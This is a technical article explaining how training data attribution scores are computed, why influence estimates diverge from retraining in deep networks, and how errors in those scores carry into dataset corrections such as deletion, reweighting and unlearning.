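# How errors in training data attribution propagate into the corrections built on them

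## Attribution scores and the corrections built on them

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example in a machine-learning model's training set contributed to a particular behaviour of the model, and give each example a score. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists many uses for these scores, including choosing training data, tracing where a model learned a fact and paying the people who supplied the data. Developers can also use the scores to repair a faulty model. They can delete the highest-scoring examples, change their weight in training, rewrite them, or edit the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen them. A correction is any such change based on the scores. The scores that researchers can feasibly compute for large neural networks are often wrong, which may lead developers to correct the wrong thing.

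Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, give an example small enough to follow throughout. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an openly released language model, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of about 25,000 documents that teach a model to act as an assistant. One behavior they studied was telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. To measure it, they wrote 100 questions and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers against a rubric.

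A developer who wants to remove this habit will ask which documents caused it. A text search is the obvious first step, and about 0.2% of the documents, some 50 of them, pair "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". But a document can contain the phrase without having taught the model anything new, and a conversation about a tax return may have taught it to soothe. The culprits are the examples that cause the unwanted behaviour, whatever they look like. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which examples cause a worse fault, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave far outside that subject.

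### Influence as a counterfactual

To say that a document caused the habit is to say something about a model that does not exist, namely the one the developer would have got by training without it. The influence of an example is the change in a chosen behaviour that would follow if the developer removed the example from training or gave it a different weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write this as

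$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}) - B(q;\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\right]$$

Here $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the model trained on the full dataset, $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the counterfactual model that results from some change to example $k$, $B$ is a number that measures the behaviour on a query $q$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the randomness of training. The formula is undefined until we choose the behaviour, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Li and colleagues call these three choices together a specification.

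*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) represents the intervention by giving each example a weight that multiplies its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 2 counts an example twice and a weight of 0 removes it, so deletion is a special case of reweighting.

The behaviour is harder to specify. The developer objects to a turn of phrase in freely written answers, and a judge's rating of those answers has no usable derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Many attribution methods need a derivative, so they replace the behaviour with a smooth stand-in, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to sample answers that show it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in of this kind for another behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable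 answer. Using a stand-in assumes that it rises and falls with the behaviour itself.

### Retraining as the yardstick

The most literal way to find an example's influence is to train again without it. This is leave-one-out retraining. For a training example $z_i$ and a test example $z_{\mathrm{te}}$, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define leave-one-out influence as

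$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\mathrm{te}};\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z_i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\mathrm{te}};\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. A positive value means that the model does worse on the test example once $z_i$ is gone, so $z_i$ was helping. Scoring a whole training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs. For the 25,000 documents that is 25,001 runs; if each took an hour, one machine would need almost three years. Even this would be too few, since two runs on identical data already give slightly different models and the effect of one example can vanish in the difference.

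Leave-one-out influence can also understate the effect of documents that overlap. If fifty documents all teach a model the same habit, removing one leaves the other forty-nine, so each may have an influence close to zero even though together they are responsible for the habit. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the joint influence of a group of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate influences.

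Subset retraining uses each run more efficiently, because every run gives a little information about every example. The developer trains multiple models, each on a random part of the data (Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a version that keeps 70% each time), and then compares the average loss of the models that lacked a given example with the average loss of those that had it. The estimate is still noisy, because thousands of other examples also vary between runs, and reducing that noise for each of 25,000 documents takes many runs. It also measures something slightly different, the average effect of an example in a smaller, random training set.

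So nobody retrains a large model once for every training example. Researchers instead compute a score that needs less compute and use a limited amount of retraining to grade it. The usual grade is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It runs from 1 for identical order, through about 0 for unrelated orders, to −1 for reversed order.

The best-known grade of this type is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. To compute it, one draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, for instance half of the whole. One trains a model on each subset and records its actual output $f(\theta_{S_j})$ on the query. For each subset one also makes a prediction, by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the outputs and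 the predictions:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

With several queries, one averages the results. Suppose the scores rank five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from weakest habit to strongest, and the true order after training is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four subsets are each off by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6\cdot 4/(5\cdot 24) = 0.8$. According to Deng and colleagues, tens to hundreds of retrained models are enough in practice for a stable LDS, however large the training set. That is far fewer than leave-one-out requires, but hundreds of training runs are still infeasible for the largest language models.

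Adding up the scores assumes that examples act independently. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) states this assumption explicitly, treating the model's behaviour as a linear function of the set of training examples. The fifty redundant documents violate it. The LDS also relies on rank correlation, which ignores scale, as Deng and colleagues point out, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same LDS as one that gets the amounts right. Finally, the LDS tests the scores on random subsets, where the many ordinary examples have a considerable effect on the result, whereas a developer acts on the few examples with the highest scores. A method can therefore have a respectable LDS and still be a poor guide to which examples to delete.

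### Families of attribution methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts the scores that take less compute by the information they use: gradients (the directions in which moving the parameters changes a loss fastest), the model's internal states, external text embeddings, and shared words. Five families of scores recur in the experiments on corrections.

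- Influence functions use gradients and the curvature of the training loss at the finished model to estimate, without retraining, how the behaviour would shift if an example's weight changed slightly.
- Trajectory methods, such as TracIn, go back over checkpoints saved during training and add up how far a step on the example would have moved the behaviour at each of them.
- Datamodels, which take their name from *Datamodels* (2022), are regressions fitted to many retrained networks; they predict the behaviour from the list of examples in the training subset, and each example's coefficient is its score.
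- Similarity methods give a high score to examples that resemble the behaviour, either in their wording or in the activations (internal numerical states) that they produce in the network.
- A language model can also act as judge, reading each training example and rating how likely it is to encourage the behaviour.

Rosser and Lee tried several of these methods on the same 25,000 documents. For influence functions they used EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the curvature feasible to compute for a language model. It took about two hours on eight high-end processors, the most compute of any method they tried. For a similarity score they adapted a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which represents a change in behaviour and a training example as activation vectors and compares their directions. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates the activations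 of answers with the habit from those of answers without it, and ran it over the training set. Their judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which rated every document from −5 to 5.

Influence functions, trajectory methods and datamodels all try to estimate a counterfactual. Using similarity scores or judges instead relies on the assumption that a model picks up a habit from examples that look like it. That assumption is often sensible, but it fails when the cause does not look like the effect, which is when attribution would be most useful.

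### Corrections and what they take from the scores

The simplest correction is to delete documents and retrain. Rosser and Lee ranked the documents, removed the top 10% (and in a second pass the top 25%), and retrained from the same starting model. As a baseline, they also removed equally many documents at random, because losing 2,500 documents may change a model whichever ones they are. Deletion uses the scores only to choose which documents to remove. The order within that set doesn't matter, and neither do the predicted effect sizes, unless the developer uses them to set the cutoff.

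Reweighting keeps the examples but changes how much they count. Luo and colleagues multiply the loss of every selected example by one common factor, 2 by default for upweighting, so they need only the set of examples and a sign indicating whether to raise or lower their weight. Deng and colleagues describe FairIF, a method for reducing differences in error rates between groups of people. It estimates each example's influence on those rates and computes the new weights from the estimates, so the size of each score also matters because it helps determine how much the weight changes.

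A developer can also change what an example teaches, by relabelling it for a classifier or rewriting the response for a language model. Deng and colleagues report one relabelling method that estimates the effect of giving each example a different label and picks the label accordingly. For language models, Luo and colleagues keep the user's instruction and replace the answer with one that shows the wanted behaviour or its opposite. They use the scores only to choose which examples to rewrite, because an influence function predicts the effect of giving the original answer more or less weight. A new answer moves the parameters in a new direction, and the old score doesn't predict the effect of that change.

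Unlearning edits the trained model, without retraining it, so that it behaves as if certain examples, the forget set, had never been in the data, while keeping what it learned from the rest, the retain set. Some unlearning methods need only the forget set, so attribution scores affect them only when someone uses the scores to choose that set. Others depend on the scores far more closely. For models whose loss is convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, Deng and colleagues describe methods that estimate how the parameters would change if an example were absent and then make that change in one step. The estimate is itself the correction, so any error in it goes straight into the model.

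### How a correction inherits a fault

Selection error is choosing the wrong examples, by missing culprits or flagging innocent ones. Suppose the habit had exactly 50 culprits, and the developer deleted the 2,500 documents with the highest scores, including 40 of the culprits. The discovery rate, the fraction of the culprits identified, would be 0.8. Ten culprits would remain in the data and continue to contribute to the habit, and 2,460 innocent documents would be gone, along with whatever the model would have learned from them. Deleting 2,500 documents at random would catch five culprits on average. Every correction can have selection error because it starts by picking examples.

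An effect-size error occurs when attribution identifies the right training examples but misjudges how much the model would change without them. Suppose the scores for twenty examples that do cause an unwanted behavior imply that deleting them will reduce it from 60% of answers to 5%, but after retraining it still appears in 40%. Deleting them was still useful, and the harm comes from relying on the forecast. The developer might stop at twenty when more examples are responsible, a scheme that turns scores into weights might set them too high or too low, or a one-step unlearning method might move the parameters too far or not far enough.

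Specification mismatch arises when a score answers a different counterfactual question from the one the correction depends on. Li and colleagues separate it from approximation error, which is a bad estimate of the right quantity. A mismatched score can be perfectly accurate. They show this for similarity. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of features that a network computes for input $x$, freeze those features, and put a linear readout $w^\top\phi(x)$ on top. Now take one training step of size $\eta$ whose only aim is to raise the readout on training example $x_k$. The step adds $\eta\,\phi(x_k)$ to $w$, and the readout on the query $q$ therefore changes by

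$$\eta\,\langle \phi(q), \phi(x_k)\rangle$$

which is the similarity score up to a constant. So similarity is an exact influence, but for an odd intervention, one that ignores the example's label and involves no retraining. Li and colleagues set out what the main methods estimate in the same terms:

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the example | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Linear readout on the query | An added loss term | One step |
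| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | More weight | One step |
| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | More weight | Steps added up over the run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | A vanishingly small increase in weight | Re-optimisation close to the finished model |
| Leave-one-out | The behaviour of interest | Removal | Full retraining |

A developer who deletes 2,500 documents and fully retrains the model wants to know how this changes the behaviour of interest. An influence function differs in the behaviour it measures, how it changes the data and how it treats retraining, and computing it more precisely doesn't remove any of these differences. Even leave-one-out retraining only partly matches what the developer does, because it removes documents one at a time rather than all together.

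A mismatch has the same effects as the other two faults, because it either puts the wrong examples at the top or gets the amounts wrong. The remedy is different, though, since the developer has to change what the scores measure rather than how they are calculated. The developer cannot easily tell from the outcome which fault is to blame. If the model still tells people that their feelings are valid after the correction, the scores may have missed the responsible examples, overstated the effect of the deleted ones, or predicted a change in log-probability that never showed in the written answers. There may also be no small set of responsible examples, because the model behaved this way before fine-tuning or because thousands of documents each contributed a little. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to know which examples were responsible without relying on the scores,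 and in most real training sets nobody knows that.

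## Theory: why influence estimates go wrong in deep networks

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how strongly a fitted model depends on a single observation, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. They work well for simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, where they closely predict the result of leave-one-out retraining. But each step of the derivation relies on an assumption that such models satisfy and deep networks usually do not.

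### Deriving the influence function

The derivation here follows Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, who applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

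Now give one example, $z_k$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_k,\theta)$$

With $\epsilon=1/n$ the example counts twice, and with $\epsilon=-1/n$ it is removed. The definition of $\theta(\epsilon)$ assumes a unique minimum, because otherwise $\theta(\epsilon)$ does not specify a single model. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial parameters.

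At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

This step assumes training has converged. In practice, developers stop sooner to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at the finished model is not zero.

If the equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. Taking that derivative and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

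$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_k,\theta^\star)=0 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta^\star)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along separate directions, and inverting it means dividing by them. That requires every eigenvalue to differ from zero. In trained networks most of them cluster near zero, so a tiny error in a gradient can become an enormous error in the result. Some are negative, which means that the model is not at a minimum at all.

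The last step turns a movement of the parameters into a change in the behaviour $B$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dB}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla B(\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta^\star)$$

The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change, which is larger where the loss is flat, and the behaviour's gradient converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that giving the example more weight strengthens the behaviour. Multiplying the score by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in behaviour from deleting the example.

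That forecast is accurate only if the change is small enough for a straight line to approximate it. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to $n$ observations by least squares, so that $\theta^\star$ is their mean. The formula predicts that deleting $x_k$ moves the mean by $(\theta^\star-x_k)/n$. The true shift is $(\theta^\star-x_k)/(n-1)$, so with 100 observations the prediction is only 1% too small. But if 50 of the 100 observations are identical, deleting all 50 moves the mean twice as far as the sum of the predicted shifts. The error occurs even though this model satisfies every other assumption.

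The finished formula also contains no information about the course of training. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), it therefore cannot reflect the optimiser's bias toward certain solutions or when in training an example was used. Nor can it separate stages of training. Computing it over pretraining and fine-tuning data together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, and few fine-tuned models come close to that. Unrolled differentiation instead follows a change in an example's weight through every training step, which requires a record of the run but not a converged model.

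### Damping

Researchers make the Hessian invertible by changing it in two ways. They first write it as $H=G+R$ and drop $R$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, while $R$ contains the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters, multiplied by how wrong the outputs still are. They keep $G$ because it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. They then add a constant $\lambda$, the damping, to every eigenvalue. Without the first change, the damping would have to be very large. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) measured a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier, where typical regularisation was around 0.0001.

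Let $b_j$ and $g_j$ be the components of the behaviour's gradient and the example's gradient along direction $j$, and $h_j$ the curvature there. The damped score is

$$-\sum_j \frac{b_j\,g_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

Damping hardly affects directions whose curvature is well above $\lambda$, but it shrinks the contribution of flatter ones. This can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.01. Example A has gradient products (the terms $-b_jg_j$) of 1 and 0.1 in those directions, and example B has 30 and 0.

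| | Steep direction | Flat direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no damping | 1/10 = 0.1 | 0.1/0.01 = 10 | 10.1 |
| B, no damping | 30/10 = 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A, damping 0.1 | 1/10.1 ≈ 0.10 | 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.91 | 1.01 |
| B, damping 0.1 | 30/10.1 ≈ 2.97 | 0 | 2.97 |

Without damping, A scores more than three times as high as B, but with damping of 0.1, B scores higher. The scores are equal at a damping of about 0.025. A developer with time to inspect only one document would therefore choose A or B depending on a constant meant to keep the arithmetic stable.

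Each ranking can be right, depending on how long training continues after an example's weight changes. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, and the developer gives an example more weight and continues gradient descent from the finished model. The steep direction settles almost at once, and the flat one takes much longer. When the step sizes add up to 10, the effects per unit of weight are about 1.05 for A and 3.0 for B, close to the damped scores. A overtakes B when the step sizes add up to about 34, and its effect eventually approaches 10.1. Choosing the damping is therefore roughly like choosing how long to continue training.

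In practice, the choice of damping matters a good deal. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 in one version of influence functions tripled the LDS. Finding the best value by trial and error requires retraining the model many times, which influence functions are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues instead use the trained model alone to compute an indicator between 0 and 1 that depends on the damping, and choose the damping at which it is 0.5. This usually gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best. Setting the damping at a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. Some methods are less sensitive to damping. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that on image generators, one form of influence function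 worked reasonably well at any sufficiently small damping, whereas TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

Even a well-behaved curvature matrix is far too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the matrix alone has some 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes two simplifications. It sets the curvature between different layers to zero, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the incoming activations $a$ and the gradient $s$ at the layer's output, computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

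$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes ss^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^{\top}\big]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Inverting this product only requires inverting its two factors, so two matrices with 4,096 rows each replace one with 17 million.

The replacement is exact if activations and gradients vary independently, but in networks they often don't. For example, a layer with a single weight might have $a=1$ and $s=0$ on half the data, and $a=0$ and $s=1$ on the other half. The weight's gradient is then always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC gives $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. EK-FAC, the version that Rosser and Lee used on their 25,000 documents, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the average squared gradient along each of them. That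 would fix this example, but it doesn't help when the directions are wrong.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured the effect of each simplification, using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained these on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 models per setting to obtain the LDS. Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave better scores. EK-FAC scored higher than K-FAC but lower than the versions that did not factor the layers. In an eight-layer network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), going from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 58% of the total error in the curvature. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every method, including the exact Hessian.

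### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence estimates in neural networks disagree with retraining mostly because they accurately estimate a different quantity. They went from leave-one-out retraining to the practical estimate in five steps and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each:

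1. Retrain from the finished model instead of the original starting point (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise movement away from the finished parameters, which is the effect of damping (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training objective with one for which the finished model is already optimal (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the model's response with a straight-line approximation (linearisation error).
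5. Solve the resulting equations approximately (solver error).

The third step leads to a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. If $\theta^s$ stands for the finished parameters, whether or not training converged, and $f(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on input $x_i$, the response is

$$\theta^{\mathrm{PB}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z_k,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

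The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new output on an example is from the old one. For squared-error and cross-entropy losses, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the original labels. When an example is deleted, $\epsilon$ is negative, so the objective rewards a higher loss on that example and penalises changes in the other predictions and in the parameters.

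Repeating the derivation with this objective removes most of the earlier difficulties. At $\theta^s$ the divergence and the parameter penalty are both at their minimum, so the gradient is zero without any assumption about convergence. The second derivative of the divergence there is exactly $G$, because the term $R$ is multiplied by an output error that has become zero, and the penalty contributes $\lambda$ along every direction. The result is

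$$\frac{d\theta^{\mathrm{PB}}}{d\epsilon}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta^s)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the damped formula, and here nobody has dropped a term or added a constant for convenience. What looked like two repairs to an estimate of retraining are exact parts of the influence for a different objective.

To test the argument, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, on tasks ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. In logistic regression, all five differences were small. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. Across five image classifiers, the estimated changes in test loss had linear correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response, but no consistent relation to the changes after retraining.

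These results should be applied to corrections with some care. Deletion depends on how examples are ranked, and for one of the five classifiers the rank correlation was only 0.52, although the linear correlation was 0.93. The agreement also concerns one deletion at a time. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it can bring the estimate closer to the proximal Bregman response while moving that response further from the result of retraining.

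Bae and colleagues also defend the non-convergence gap. They argue that when a model that has not converged trains for longer without one example, most of the change comes from the extra training, so an estimate that excludes this effect is more informative. The argument is good for training that continues from the already trained model. But a developer who deletes documents and retrains from the original starting point for the usual number of steps adds no extra training, and wants to know the difference between two runs of equal length.

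The proximal Bregman response has since become a standard reference for checking influence estimates. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC against it, partly because leave-one-out retraining required too much compute, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. This comparison tests whether the software computes the intended quantity. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well that quantity captures training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits.

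### Why predictions fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues examined each assumption to see which could be repaired. They found that convexity is unnecessary. If the Hessian is invertible at the finished model, then after a small change in the weights on training examples, there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient is the same as before, and the usual formula describes how that point moves. If the Hessian is not invertible, the parameters can be restricted to move only along directions with substantial curvature. However, retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby point.

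They therefore followed the training run itself. Let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with the example's weight, $\eta_t$ the step size and $H_t$ the Hessian at that step. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta_t)-\eta_t H_t\,\delta_t$$

Trajectory methods such as TracIn add up the middle term, which is the direct effect of the example, over training. They leave out the last term, which carries the effects of earlier steps forward. Where the curvature is negative, that term makes existing differences grow. With a curvature of −5 and a step size of 0.01, a difference grows by 5% at each step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

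Including the missing term repairs the calculation of $\delta_t$, but it doesn't stop the growth. Every influence method multiplies a rate of change by a change in weight, and this works only while the resulting difference between the models stays small. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between the two runs has an upper bound that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. They then gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, a language model, on sentiment classification and ResNet, an image classifier, on photographs. In both cases the distance grew exponentially, even though they kept the order of the data and all random numbers identical between runs.

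The predictions also got worse as training continued. For each of 32 training examples, Schioppa and colleagues slightly lowered its weight, continued training and recorded the loss on 16 test examples at every step. In BERT, the influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, then the correlation quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. In ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of training steps ahead, and that comparing them with full retraining is a mistake.

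Their correction stays within that limit. When the model misclassified a test example, they took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the correct one and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On sentiment classification, this fixed many more errors than relabelling random examples that had the same wrong label. For the image classifier, where the scores had been less predictive, the success rate was only 2% higher than with random examples.

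The fading may come partly from comparing single runs. Two runs can drift far apart while the average over many runs still shifts in a predictable direction. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the result of training as a probability distribution over models and examines how deleting training data changes that distribution.

### When only the finished model is available

Anyone can download an open model, but few people have the means to repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that in this situation one cannot measure how much an example contributed to the model, because that would require going back in time. They propose to measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example, and to use further training as the reference. Starting from the finished parameters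 $\theta^f$, one trains a little longer on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and, separately, on the dataset without example $i$, written $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$. The reference score is

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[B\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi)\big)-B\big(\theta^f+\Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi)\big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters and $\xi$ stands for the random elements of training, such as the order of the data. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of simply training for longer, and averaging removes much of the effect of chance.

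For short further training, several familiar methods approximate this score. Approximating the training loss by its slope alone gives the product of the example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient. Adding curvature gives the damped influence function. The derivation needs neither a convex loss nor a converged model. For an unconverged model, it produces an additional term that depends on how far the model would move if training on the full dataset continued. Existing methods ignore this term.

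Wei and colleagues compared the methods with further training on four tables of data, a set of photographs and a set of film reviews, averaging over 100 random orders. The plain gradient product often matched further training best at first but got worse as training continued. Most influence functions stayed steadier, and some improved, but they never matched as well as the gradient product did at its best. These results look better than the fading that Schioppa and colleagues found, perhaps because averaging cancels some of the divergence between single runs. On the photographs and film reviews, however, agreement was much lower for every method, and Wei and colleagues question whether the scores there resemble further training at all.

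Even with a good match, the estimate would measure the wrong thing for some corrections. Suppose a model learned a habit from a document early in training, and the finished model fits that document almost perfectly. The document's gradient is then close to zero, so further training with or without it makes little difference. The damped score is also close to zero, because damping keeps the division by small curvatures from offsetting the small gradient. Yet a model trained from the start without the document might never have acquired the habit.

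### A rescue or a different claim

The reinterpretations give the damped formula a well-defined meaning for an unconverged network, and researchers can now test a faster solver without training thousands of models. They do not restore the original claim that influence functions predict retraining. Developers can reasonably use the scores for corrections that stay close to the finished model, such as brief fine-tuning or a small unlearning step. For deletion followed by full retraining, the proximal Bregman response is a substitute for the quantity they need, and the theory does not establish how good a substitute it is. In Li and colleagues' terms, much of the approximation error has turned out to be specification mismatch.

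Retraining still matters to the scores, though. Hong and colleagues measured LDS using models retrained on half the data, and better curvature still improved it. The same experiments suggest when the proximal Bregman response and the effect of retraining diverge. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for under 4% of the total curvature error but about 72% of the total drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for about 5% of the drop. This fits the theory, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is exact for the proximal Bregman response at any stage, while the term it omits is largest when the model still makes many errors. A fine-tuning run that stops after a few passes may be closer to the 10-epoch case.

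All of these reference quantities also assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that this assumption fails when a model generates its own training data, as language models do in reinforcement learning, because an example changes what the model writes next and so what it learns from later. Rege constructs a small case in which an example's influence is positive if the later data stay fixed and negative if the altered model collects new data. A developer who relied on the score for fixed data would push the behaviour in the wrong direction, even if the score was exact.

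## Theory: how an error in a score becomes an error in the correction

Most corrections use only the top of the ranking. Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of documents with the highest scores, so an error further down mattered only if it kept a document that caused the behaviour from being deleted. The damage from a wrong score therefore depends on where it falls in the ranking and on how the behaviour responds when only some of its causes are removed.

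### Choosing the highest scores

Suppose the scores of the training examples and the true influences they estimate follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The top 1% of examples by score have an average score of 2.67. But an example with score $s$ has an expected true influence of only $0.3s$, so the average true influence of these examples is about 0.8.

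Picking extremes exaggerates the expected benefit because it picks large errors along with large effects. One can write each score as

$$s = 0.3\,t + 0.954\,e$$

where $t$ is the true influence and $e$ is an error with the same spread that is unrelated to $t$. An example can reach the top of the list because $t$ is large or because $e$ is. At this correlation it is mostly $e$: of the average score of 2.67, about 2.43 comes from the error and 0.24 from true influence. Stricter selection widens the gap. In the top 0.1% the average score is 3.37 and the average true influence 1.01.

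A forecast that adds up the raw scores would overstate the benefit more than threefold. Multiplying every score by 0.3 corrects the forecast, although finding that factor takes some retraining. The scaling doesn't change the ranking, so it fixes the effect-size error but not the selection error.

The weak score is still far better than chance. Randomly chosen examples have an average true influence of 0, so the flagged examples' average of 0.8 is 30% of what a perfect ranking would achieve. About 5.6% of the flagged examples belong to the true top 1%, compared with 1% of a random set. But about a fifth of the flagged examples have a true influence below the dataset average.

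Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, and a correlation over the whole dataset may not hold at the extremes. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can fail there in linear regression, where researchers usually trust influence functions. An example's leverage $h$, which lies between 0 and 1, is high when its inputs are unusual. The true effect of removing the example is the influence estimate divided by $1-h$. If two examples have estimates of 3 and 2 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.6, their true effects are 3.3 and 5, so the estimates rank them in the wrong order. Most examples have low leverage, so the estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still put the wrong example first.

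*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this. It fits a line to 1,000 points drawn around a slope of −1, plus a single point a million units away along both axes, which pulls the fitted slope to almost +1. The fitted line passes so close to the distant point that the point's influence score is tiny. When influence scores were used to choose one point to drop, they selected an ordinary point, and the slope stayed positive. Leave-one-out refitting correctly identified the distant point.

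### When some of the culprits remain

Deleting a fixed share of the examples that cause a behaviour can change the behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. In a hypothetical set of 20,000 training examples, 500 cause the behaviour. Attribution flags 500 examples, and 200 of them are among those causes, so the discovery rate is 40%. Deleting 500 examples at random would remove 12 or 13 of the causes on average.

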